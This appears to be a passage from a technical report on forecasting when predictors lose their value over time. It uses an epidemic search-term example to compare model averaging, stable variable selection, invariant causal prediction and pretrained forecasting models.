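The study suggests that refitting matters much more than updating the list of features, but only if the list is long. Monthly retraining of a model with 20,000 features can move weight from those that have stopped working to others already on the list, which achieves much of what reselection would. ARGO did something similar with its 100 terms. A model with seven predictors, like the one in Tokyo, has too few to compensate in this way.

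The detectors also had at least 2,000 labeled apps a month, and the researchers assumed that all labels were available for retraining. A health office with only twelve case counts cannot rely on refitting a long list of predictors in the same way.

### Weighting models instead of choosing one

If only one set of predictors is used at a time, a small change in the evidence can cause an abrupt switch to a different set. *Dynamic model averaging* avoids this by running many models with different predictors and giving each a weight that changes over time. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced the method in 2010 for an industrial application.

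Each model k has a probability πₖ of being the right one for the current period. The method updates the probabilities in two steps. Before each new observation, it moves them slightly toward equality:

πₖ* = πₖ^α / Σⱼ πⱼ^α

The *forgetting factor* α is a number slightly below 1. After the observation y arrives, the method multiplies each probability by pₖ(y), the probability density that model k had given to that value, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

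new πₖ = πₖ* pₖ(y) / Σⱼ πⱼ* pⱼ(y)

Suppose the office has one model that uses "fever" and another that uses "loss of smell". The "fever" model has a probability of 0.9, and α is 0.95. In each of three weeks, the "fever" model forecasts 100 cases, the other forecasts 130, and the actual count is 135. Both forecasts have a standard deviation of 20.

| Week | Weight of the "fever" model in the forecast | Combined forecast | Weight after the count arrives |
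|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 103 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 111 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 121 | 0.08 |

The forecast moves toward the better model without a separate decision to switch. Forgetting matters most after a long stable period. Suppose that for many years each count was twice as probable under the "fever" model, and that after a change each new count is twice as probable under the other model. The second model overtakes the first after 14 weeks with α = 0.95, and after 69 weeks with α = 0.99. Without forgetting, it would take as long as the stable period lasted. A lower α adapts faster but also makes the weights vary more by chance.

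A second forgetting factor, λ, controls how quickly the coefficients inside each model change. As in exponential smoothing, it gives older observations less weight, which is roughly equivalent to using a window of 1/(1 − λ) periods. That window is 100 periods when λ is 0.99 and 20 when λ is 0.95.

*Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (Koop and Korobilis, 2011) applied the method to quarterly US inflation from 1960 to 2008. Its fourteen candidate predictors, including unemployment, the money supply and consumers' expectations, can form 16,384 different sets. A full statistical model of how the economy switches between these sets would need a table of about 268 million probabilities, which the forgetting factor makes unnecessary.

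In most cases, dynamic model averaging predicted inflation more accurately than simple regressions and models with changing coefficients but a fixed set of predictors. The best predictors changed considerably over the period. *Model switching and model averaging in time-varying parameter regression models*, which compares the approximation used in dynamic model averaging with an exact calculation, also reports strong evidence that the predictors of inflation change over time.

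The health office can't run a model on every subset of forty search terms because there are too many. Limiting each model to at most two terms would leave 821 models. Averaging over them would reduce the harm from any one lucky term, but the weights would still depend on recent forecast errors, so several lucky models could together get most of the weight for a while.

### Selecting on all the data and estimating on recent data

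Reselecting on a short window treats old data as equally outdated for choosing predictors and for estimating their coefficients. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, argue that forecasters should treat these two tasks differently. Old data can bias the estimate of a coefficient's current value. But selecting a predictor only requires knowing whether it has any effect at all. An irrelevant predictor has no effect in any period, so old data are just as useful as new data for ruling it out.

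Their selection method, OCMT ("one covariate at a time multiple testing"), regresses the target on each candidate separately. It keeps a candidate if its t-ratio, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, exceeds

c = Φ⁻¹(1 − p / (2N^δ))

in absolute value. Here N is the number of candidates, p is the significance level, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and δ is usually 1. The cut-off rises with the number of candidates to guard against chance. For forty search terms and a level of 5%, it is about 3.2. A term with a correlation of 0.5 has a t-ratio of about 2.0 in twelve weeks and 5.9 in two years, so the office would normally miss it with the short window and find it with the long one.

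Chudik and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, this method finds all the relevant predictors and rejects all the pure noise, even if the coefficients change. The main condition is that a predictor's average effect over the sample is not zero and does not shrink toward zero too quickly. A predictor whose coefficient is 2, then 0, then 1 meets this condition, but one whose coefficient is +1 for half the sample and −1 for the other half does not, although it is relevant throughout.

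The proof also limits how many candidates can be correlated with the target only because they are correlated with a relevant predictor. Their number must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations. Search terms could easily break this condition, because most symptom searches rise and fall together. OCMT would then keep nearly all forty terms, and the office would again have too many coefficients to estimate. A later extension by Sharifvaghefi addresses this by first separating out the movements the candidates share.

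They tested the approach on simulated data with four relevant predictors whose coefficients jumped during the sample. The table gives the average squared forecast error with 100 candidate predictors and 200 observations. "Light" and "heavy" refer to how quickly the weight of old observations declined.

| Method | Equal weights | Light down-weighting | Heavy down-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCMT, old data down-weighted only in estimation | 30.7 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
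| OCMT, old data down-weighted in selection and estimation | 30.7 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| LASSO | 31.8 | 31.5 | 34.6 |

Giving old data less weight when estimating the model reduced forecast error by up to 6%. Also giving it less weight when selecting the predictors cancelled that gain or made the forecasts much worse. With equal weights, OCMT and LASSO each found 85% of the relevant predictors, but OCMT kept about 4 predictors in total and LASSO kept about 17.

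The two-step approach did not work as well with LASSO. When Chudik and colleagues selected predictors with LASSO on equally weighted data and then estimated the coefficients by least squares on down-weighted data, the forecasts were generally worse than those from running LASSO once on down-weighted data. A likely reason is that LASSO selects many irrelevant predictors but keeps their coefficients small, which least squares does not do.

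On real data, they forecast monthly returns for 28 large US stocks from 40 candidate predictors. Down-weighting old data in selection made the 8,659 forecasts significantly worse. OCMT with equal weights in selection predicted the direction of the return correctly 56.1% of the time, compared with at most 55.3% for LASSO and the other methods. But it selected only 0.07 predictors per forecast on average, so it usually forecast from the average past return alone. In forecasts of economic growth in 33 countries, OCMT selected about 0.1 predictors, and no method significantly beat a simple model based on the latest growth rate. The real data are therefore stronger evidence that strict selection helps than that old data help to find useful predictors.

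Selecting on all the data also makes the set of predictors very slow to change. Suppose the office has two years of data when "fever" stops predicting cases, with the same coefficients and noise as in the earlier example. If selection gives all weeks equal weight, "fever" will pass the test for roughly another 70 years, because the early evidence was so strong. The office would have to rely on estimation to shrink its coefficient. If estimation gives each week 0.95 times the weight of the following week, the coefficient falls to half its old value after 14 weeks and to a tenth after 45.

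A newly relevant term enters sooner. If it had no effect in the previous two years of data, it would pass the test after about 23 weeks. The rule with a twelve-week window and a correlation cut-off of 0.5 selected it after only five weeks, but also selected several irrelevant terms.

### Tracking relevance in a data stream

Data streams with thousands of observations allow a selection method to watch each feature separately. Barddal, Enembreck and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Decision Stumps for Dynamic Feature Selection on Data Streams*, designed a method called ABFS for this. Its building block is the decision stump, a decision tree with a single split on a single feature. It works as follows:

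1. A stump collects data for a set period, such as 500 records, and selects the feature that best separates the classes, provided that the feature is informative enough.
2. Records that the stump classifies wrongly get more weight, and those it classifies correctly get less. If it is right 80% of the time, the weights are multiplied by 2.5 and 0.625.
3. A new stump repeats the process on the reweighted records, without the features already selected. It therefore looks for a feature that helps where the earlier ones fail.
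4. A change detector such as ADWIN monitors the errors of each stump. If it raises an alarm, ABFS drops that stump's feature and every feature selected after it, and the main classifier starts learning again.

The last step drops the later features too because ABFS chose them to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Barddal and colleagues tested ABFS on artificial streams of 200,000 records, each with two changes. With 100 irrelevant features added, ABFS raised the average accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier by 7.7 percentage points and that of a nearest-neighbor classifier by 12.0 points. But it lowered the accuracy of the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree by 5.8 points, because the tree already drops outdated branches and the two forms of adaptation interfered with each other. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose ABFS's settings on the same kinds of streams.

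ABFS would not suit the health office, because a stump that needs 500 weekly records would take almost ten years to select its first search term.

### Unstable choices and changing explanations

A method that often changes its predictors may be following real changes or noise. Haug and colleagues measure the stability of the selected set over the last w periods as

1 − [(1/m) Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k/m)(1 − k/m)]

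where m is the number of candidates, k is the number selected, and sⱼ² is the variance of a series that is 1 when the method selects candidate j and 0 when it does not. A set that never changes scores 1, and random selection scores about 0.

If the office uses three of forty search terms and replaces one from one week to the next, the stability over those two weeks is 0.64. Replacing two gives 0.28, and replacing all three gives −0.08. By this measure, the wave-by-wave reselection in Tokyo, which never chose the same predictor twice, was no more stable than random selection.

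The stability measure treats a switch from "fever" to "high temperature" as a complete change, although the two terms carry nearly the same information. It also cannot distinguish noise from drift. When the relevant predictors really change, a good method should score low for a while. Haug and colleagues call measuring stability under drift an open problem.

Barddal and colleagues avoid part of the problem by running ten copies of the selection method in parallel, each on a different random part of the stream. If the copies disagree at the same moment, drift cannot be the reason. The office could similarly repeat its selection on random resamples of the same twelve weeks, preferably drawn in blocks because of autocorrelation. If the resamples give very different sets of predictors, next week's change of predictors is probably noise too.

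Frequent changes to the selected predictors can force burdensome updates of the model, and they make forecasts harder to explain. Haug and colleagues point out that an explanation of a model that keeps learning may not hold after the next update. An official who explained one week that the forecast rose because of searches for "fever" might have to explain the next week why the model no longer uses them.

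### Pretrained models that take current conditions as input

All the methods described so far learn about new conditions from target values, which arrive late. Some newer models learn general patterns in advance and then take information about current conditions as input.

PandemicLLM, which Du and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a large language model to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), its inputs include past case data, the text of public health policies, and data on virus variants from genetic sequencing. The developers turned this information into text prompts and trained the model to predict the category of the admissions trend, from falling to rising, one and three weeks ahead.

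Such a model could in principle react to a new variant before hospital data reflect it, which reselecting predictors cannot do. But it was trained on earlier variants, so its predictions could still be wrong for one that behaves differently. *EpiLLM* (2025) adds that detailed data of this kind are often scarce or confidential.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, training a neural network on artificial datasets whose underlying causal relations shifted over time. A forecaster supplies a whole training set as input, and the network predicts in one pass, without fitting or tuning. It can therefore use the way a relation has been changing, not just its average over the window. How well this works must depend on whether the real changes resemble the artificial ones.

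Time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on thousands of different series, apply the same idea on a larger scale. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes their *zero-shot* use, in which a model receives the recent history of a new series and forecasts it without estimating any new parameters. Some also accept predictors. In *CovNovBench* (2026), for example, Chronos-2 receives the accompanying series as named inputs alongside the target's history. The office could supply all forty search terms and leave the selection to the model, but the office would then have no list of selected terms to inspect.

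*CLOUDADV* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud computers, argues that a zero-shot model needs no retraining when conditions change because it has no fitted parameters that can become outdated. This is true of the parameters, but the recent history given to the model can still be outdated. Just after an abrupt change, nearly all of that history comes from the old conditions, as in a rolling window, and the same reporting delay applies.

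The evidence on ordinary accuracy is mixed. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* reports a benchmark in which three zero-shot models all beat every statistical and neural method listed. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites other benchmarks in which zero-shot models are competitive with carefully tuned models built for the task, but no better. The results are hard to compare partly because the standard test series also appear in public training collections, so a model may have been trained on the data used to test it.

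*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared six versions of these models with four classical methods on 30 datasets. On short seasonal series, zero-shot models were the only good option when less than a fifth of the history was available. With more history, classical methods overtook them on half of these datasets. This suggests that pretrained models could be most useful to forecasters with little data, including those who have just discarded their old data after a change. Refitting can still help. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that further training on the target dataset consistently improved on zero-shot forecasts.

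Average accuracy can hide failures during abrupt changes, when accuracy matters most. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites a test on traffic speeds in which the average error was 3 miles per hour, but the error while traffic conditions were changing was close to 11.

*Position* (2026) therefore proposes judging forecasting models mainly by their time to recovery, the number of observations a model needs after a structural break before its error returns to the earlier level. Haug and colleagues defined a nearly identical measure in 2022. In the "fever" example, the time to recovery is how long the office keeps using the worthless term. Researchers need the date of the break to calculate it, so they will mostly have to use simulated breaks or documented ones, such as a change in testing rules.

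## Choosing predictors that keep their value

A forecaster can also look for predictors that will stay useful and then keep that set fixed. This avoids repeatedly selecting predictors that just happened to do well over a few weeks of data. However, it is hard to judge in advance which predictors will last, because the only evidence is their past behavior.

### Flu searches from the 2009 pandemic

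In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) used data from the 2009 swine flu pandemic to look for search terms that would stay predictive. They reasoned that a pandemic amplifies both the searches of sick people and those of healthy people following the news, making the two easier to tell apart.

They took weekly US search volumes for 42 flu terms and grouped them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each series in a group of its own and keeps merging the most similar groups. For this step they used only searches from March 2009 to August 2010, without case counts. After inspecting the result, they settled on three clusters:

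- Nine terms, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", peaked sharply in early 2009 and had a second, broader rise later.
- A cluster that included "flu precautions" peaked in early 2009 and then stayed low.
- A noisier cluster, with broad symptoms such as "fever" and "sore throat", was highest in late 2009.

During the pandemic, the nine-term cluster correlated most strongly with cases, while the "flu precautions" cluster followed media coverage more closely. A forecaster in 2010 could therefore have picked the nine terms without knowing how they would perform later.

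Mesquita and colleagues then trained linear regressions on data from August 2010 onward and tested them on six later periods, which began in the summers of 2013 to 2018. They measured accuracy by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1. A constant forecast equal to the test-period mean has an R² of 0, and any forecast with a larger mean squared error than that has a negative R². If weekly counts in the test period have a variance of 400, a mean squared error of 100 gives an R² of 0.75, and a mean squared error of 500 gives an R² of −0.25.

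The nine terms had an R² of 0.90 to 0.97 in the six periods. They did better than all 42 terms in four periods, equally well in one and worse in the last. To check whether any short list would have done as well, Mesquita and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of nine terms for each period. The average R² of the random sets was between 0.56 and 0.81. The original nine terms beat more than 90% of the random sets in five of the six periods and 60% in the last.

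Statistical selection was about as accurate as the cluster. LASSO matched the cluster's accuracy but chose different terms for different seasons. Ranking terms by their correlation with cases sometimes did better than the cluster, but the number of terms it needed varied from 34 in one season to one ("influenza a") in others. The cluster's main advantage is therefore that its terms stay the same, so officials can explain the model and don't have to reselect terms.

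The score of five out of six is limited evidence for the cluster because the test periods overlap. All but the last include the severe 2017–18 season, so that one winter could account for much of the cluster's lead.

The last period also had the longest training data, which reduces the advantage of a short list of predictors. By the least-squares formula given earlier, estimating 42 coefficients from three years of weekly data adds about 27% of the noise variance to the squared error, and estimating nine adds about 6%. With eight years of data, the figures are about 10% and 2%. Mesquita and colleagues compared sets of search terms with each other but not with a forecast that repeats the latest count. Google Flu Trends did worse than that kind of forecast.

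### COVID-19 searches

Mesquita and colleagues repeated the work on US COVID-19 cases from March 2020 to May 2023, using 68 search terms. They trained each model on twelve weeks of data and moved the window forward through 142 splits. Following ARGO, they also gave the linear regression the case counts from the previous four weeks and chose a delay of zero to three weeks for each term.

R² was above 0.6 for some splits and near or below zero for others. Mesquita and colleagues stress that no one could achieve the high values systematically, because they depended too much on where the split fell.

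With 68 search terms and only twelve weeks of data, least squares has no unique solution, so a perfect fit in the window is little evidence that the forecasts will be accurate. Using only the best cluster did not solve this problem, because it was the largest of the three and so must have had at least 23 terms, about twice the number of weeks. It gave better forecasts than using all 68 terms, but the improvement was smaller than for flu.

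Some of that improvement may also come from hindsight, because the researchers formed the COVID-19 clusters using data from the whole period, including the test weeks. The flu clusters don't have this problem. The COVID-19 clustering did not use case counts, so the data leakage is milder than if the researchers had selected terms by their correlation with future cases. But a forecaster in 2021 could not have grouped the terms by how people would search in 2022.

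In the random forests, the importance of "loss of smell" and "loss taste" declined significantly after early 2022, when Omicron had replaced Delta, while that of "covid cases" and "testing" stayed fairly stable. The significance is probably overstated, because neighbouring training windows share eleven of their twelve weeks. Still, the decline of "loss of smell" is a warning for anyone choosing search terms by judgment. In 2020 it would have looked like an ideal choice, since few healthy people have a reason to search for it.

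### Predictors that passed every earlier change

A more formal approach is to keep only predictors whose relation to the target was the same under all past conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a test for this called *invariant causal prediction*. They assume that some set of predictors satisfies

Y = μ + Σⱼ γⱼXⱼ + ε

with the same coefficients γⱼ and the same noise distribution in every period, while the predictors themselves may change in any way. The direct causes of the target form such a set if nothing has interfered with the target itself. The faster version of their method works as follows:

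1. Divide the past data into periods with different conditions, such as before and after a lockdown.
2. For every possible set of predictors, fit one regression to all the data and compute its errors.
3. Test whether the errors have the same mean and the same variance in each period as in the others, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests. Reject the set if they do not.
4. Keep only the predictors that appear in every set that survived.

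A slower version fits the regression without one period and checks whether it forecasts that period as well as it should.

If each set's test has a 5% error rate, the final selection includes a predictor from outside the true set at most 5% of the time. This is because the true set passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, step 4 removes every predictor outside it.

Suppose the health office has data on contacts between people as well as searches for "fever". Measured as deviations from their means, cases equal contacts plus noise with a variance of 1, and "fever" searches equal cases plus searches by healthy people. In a quiet period, the variance of contacts is 1 and that of searches by healthy people is 0.25. In a later period of heavy news coverage, both variances are 4. The table gives the best coefficients and the squared error for each set of predictors.

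| Predictors | Coefficients, quiet period | Coefficients, news period | Error, quiet period | Error, news period | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 5.00 | No |
| Contacts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "Fever" | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 2.22 | No |
| Contacts and "fever" | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | No |

Given enough data, contacts are the only predictor selected. In the quiet period, an office that used both predictors would have had one-fifth the error of an office that used only contacts. But if the first office had kept its coefficients in the news period, its error would have been 2.6 instead of 1.

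Invariant causal prediction requires the forecaster to specify which observations belong to which period. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) removes this requirement for data ordered in time. It compares coefficients and error variances across many stretches of the series, so the forecaster doesn't need to know when conditions changed. The regression can also include past values of the target and the predictors.

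The researchers applied the method to the monthly exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc from 1999 to 2017, with nine candidate predictors. The two that stood out were the share of foreign currency investments in the Swiss National Bank's assets and Swiss economic output. The first result is plausible because the bank is known to buy foreign currency to weaken the franc. The second is harder to interpret. The output series was in euros and the researchers had adjusted it with the exchange rate, so the calculation itself may account for part of the link.

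### Changes the test cannot screen for

Invariant causal prediction often selects nothing. If conditions never differed in the past, even the set with no predictors passes, so step 4 leaves nothing. If something changed the target directly, every set fails and the method again selects nothing. Pfister and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the method selects no predictors when its assumptions fail. But new variants and new testing rules change the target directly, so the method is likely to select nothing in the epidemics where forecasters most need help.

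Search terms have a further problem because illness causes searches, not the reverse. Even if people's search habits never changed, the best coefficient for a search term would depend on the size of the wave. In the example, if healthy people had searched no more in the second period than in the first, the coefficient of "fever" alone would still have moved from 0.89 to 0.95. Keeping only predictors that cause illness would remove all forty of the office's search terms, including those stable enough to be useful.

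The test also can't screen for a kind of change that has never happened before. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which the target is the sum of two causes, X₁ and X₂, plus noise. In the past data, only the level of X₁ shifted. Every set that contains X₁ then survives, so the method selects X₁ alone. This selection is correct in that X₁ is a cause, but if the level of X₂ later shifts by t, a forecast from X₁ alone has a squared error of 2 + t² (with all noise variances equal to 1), which grows without limit as t grows.

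Short periods also weaken the test. If the predictor and the noise both have a variance of 1, the difference between coefficients estimated on two 26-week periods has a standard error of about 0.28. The estimates must differ by about 0.55 to be significant, so a predictor whose coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 can still pass.

Luck also affects which predictors seem durable. If each of 68 terms had a 50% chance of failing in each new wave, eight or nine would survive three waves on average.

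### Causal predictors against all predictors

Causal predictors did not hold up better under new conditions in the largest test on real data, Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others. For diabetes, the groups differed by race.

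They sorted the predictors by hand, using published research. For diabetes, they classed four of the 25 predictors as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set of 17 also included obesity and diet, which may both contribute to diabetes and result from it. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the predictors were the most accurate in the new groups, within the margin of error. The wider causal set came next and the narrow one last. Causal predictors did not reduce the loss of accuracy between old and new groups either, and in seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all the predictors. Many of the causal models were weak, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

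Adding known effects of the target to the causal predictors improved accuracy in the new groups in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could try it. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. The conclusion also held when they removed causal predictors one at a time, in case they had misclassified one, and when they tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exception was a task about pupils' test answers, where removing the variable for the skill being tested improved accuracy, though that skill is almost certainly a cause.

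Nastl and Hardt question whether the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, but they do not dispute the theory itself. Their results apply to forecasting only by analogy, because predicting for a new group of people is different from predicting for a later period.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test had not compared stable predictors with unstable ones. In the three tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy, they found that many of the predictors labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in a task about income, were among those whose relation to the target had changed most between groups. For many of the other predictors, that relation had hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured factors influenced both the predictors and the target.

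Nastl and Hardt themselves raise a simpler possibility, that causal effects can differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the coefficients of a set of "non-causal" predictors either stayed the same or reversed in the test data. Using all the predictors worked best when these coefficients stayed the same, and using only the causal predictor worked best when they reversed. However, their equation generates the target from both kinds of predictor, so the simulation shows the value of stable coefficients, whatever makes them stable.

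Suppose a predictor has a variance of 1, is independent of the other predictors, and has a coefficient of b in training and sb in the test period. Keeping it with the old coefficient adds (1 − s)²b² to the squared error, and leaving it out adds s²b². Keeping it is therefore better when s > 1/2, meaning that it retains more than half its effect. If the effect reverses completely (s = −1), keeping the predictor adds four times as much squared error as leaving it out.

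In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) similarly conclude that a dataset can reveal an advantage of causal predictors only if non-causal correlations reverse or weaken enough under the new conditions. By that standard, Nastl and Hardt's tasks were poor tests of the theory, though they remain good evidence about how often ordinary data meet its conditions.

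### How large the change has to be

Kostin and colleagues calculate how large a change must be before causal predictors perform better. In the full version of their example, the target also affects two more predictors, X₃ and X₄. The levels of X₁, X₂ and X₃ all shift by t noise standard deviations, while X₄ keeps its old relation to the target. The table gives the squared error of models trained before the shift.

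| Shift t | Causes only (X₁, X₂) | Causes and the stable effect (X₁, X₂, X₄) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The error with all four predictors is 1/3 + t²/9. It is the lowest of the three for shifts of up to about 1.2 standard deviations, and it stays below the error with the causes alone up to about 2.4. This would explain Nastl and Hardt's results if the differences between their groups were moderate. The most accurate durable set also includes an effect of the target, so restricting the model to causes lowers its accuracy without making it more durable.

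A forecaster cannot know in advance which effects will stay stable, but can prepare several candidate models and choose among them once new data arrive. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new observations needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in squared error between the candidates, and that no method can choose reliably with far fewer. When Δ is small, the choice needs more data, but a wrong choice adds little error. In their example, Δ is ten times as large for a shift of 3 as for a shift of 1.5, so the larger shift requires about a tenth as many new observations.

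This suggests an easier response to a sudden change than selecting from forty terms again. The office could keep two or three models ready, such as one with every useful term and one with only the terms that stayed useful through earlier changes, and choose between them using the first weeks of new case counts. The mathematical guarantee requires more new observations for models with more predictors, so the candidates should be small.

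### Grouping records that measure the same thing

Some predictors fail only because their name or code has changed. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), an early study of this problem, used data from 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The hospital replaced its record system in 2008, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045, so a model trained on the old codes no longer received heart rate as an input.

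The researchers used the first 24 hours of each patient's data to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. One set of models used the 181 raw codes. Another used 68 concepts, such as heart rate and blood glucose, that clinical experts had made by combining the codes. Each year, the researchers retrained the models on all earlier years and tested them on the next.

They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average AUROC over the test years and the largest drop from the first test year. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequences, and GRU-D also models missing values.

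| Model | Average, raw codes | Average, concepts | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For predicting stays of more than three days, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with concepts. Retraining every year did not quickly restore the performance of models that used raw codes. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data. Automatic methods were less successful than the experts. Compressing the raw codes into 68 statistical components did worse than using them unchanged, and grouping codes by the words in their descriptions helped only two of the four models.

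The usual way of testing such models, which mixes all the years and splits the data at random, would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues tested this way, the random forest with raw codes scored 0.82 instead of 0.76.

This evidence comes from 2019 models tested at one hospital through one change of system, and the experts' groups apply only to that database. Five years later, Nastl and Hardt named this change as one of two cases where research suggested causal methods could help. But the grouping requires no causal knowledge. It worked because a patient's heart rate meant the same thing under both codes, and it would not have helped if a new treatment had changed how heart rate relates to the risk of death.

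The office could group its search terms in a similar way, by averaging "fever", "high temperature" and three other phrases for the same symptom. If people abandon one of the five phrases and the others stay the same, the average loses a fifth of its signal, whereas a model that relied on that phrase alone would lose its whole signal. Grouping does not protect against an event that affects all the phrases, such as a news story about fever.

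### When a weaker predictor is the better choice

Suppose the office must choose between a predictor that has a correlation of 0.8 with cases but may stop working and one with a lasting correlation of 0.5. Let cases and both predictors have a variance of 1. The lasting predictor has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 throughout. The stronger predictor has an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 while it works. If its correlation falls to zero and the office keeps the same coefficient, the error rises to 1 + 0.8² = 1.64, because the predictor now adds variation unrelated to cases to the forecasts.

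If the strong predictor is worthless for a share q of the test period, its average error is 0.36 + 1.28q. This exceeds 0.75 when q is above 0.30. For a strong correlation r and a durable correlation d, the limit is

q = ½(1 − d²/r²)

If the office could drop the strong predictor as soon as it failed, the error would rise only to 1, and the limit would be twice as high. Refitting the coefficient gives a result in between.

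| Strong predictor's correlation | Durable predictor's correlation | Limit if the old coefficient stays | Limit if the office drops it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 43% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 30% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% | 31% |

The office can also use both predictors. If they are independent, adding the strong one lowers the squared error by 0.64 while it works and raises it by 0.64 after it fails, so it is worth adding if it fails for less than half the test period. That limit is usually lower if the two are correlated, because adding the strong predictor then reduces the coefficient of the durable one. In the example with contacts and "fever", adding "fever" reduced the coefficient of contacts from 1.00 to 0.20. The pair is better than contacts alone only if heavy news coverage takes up less than a third of the test period.

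These limits don't include the time it takes to find a predictor. Reliably identifying a term with a correlation of 0.8 among forty candidates takes about 20 weeks of data, by the same calculation that gave 70 weeks for a correlation of 0.5. If the office then needs ten weeks to drop the term after it fails, as it did with "fever", and keeps the old coefficient until then, the term has to work for 23 weeks after it is found to match a durable term with a correlation of 0.5. If the office already has such a durable term, a strong term that stays relevant for less than about 43 weeks is therefore not worth looking for.
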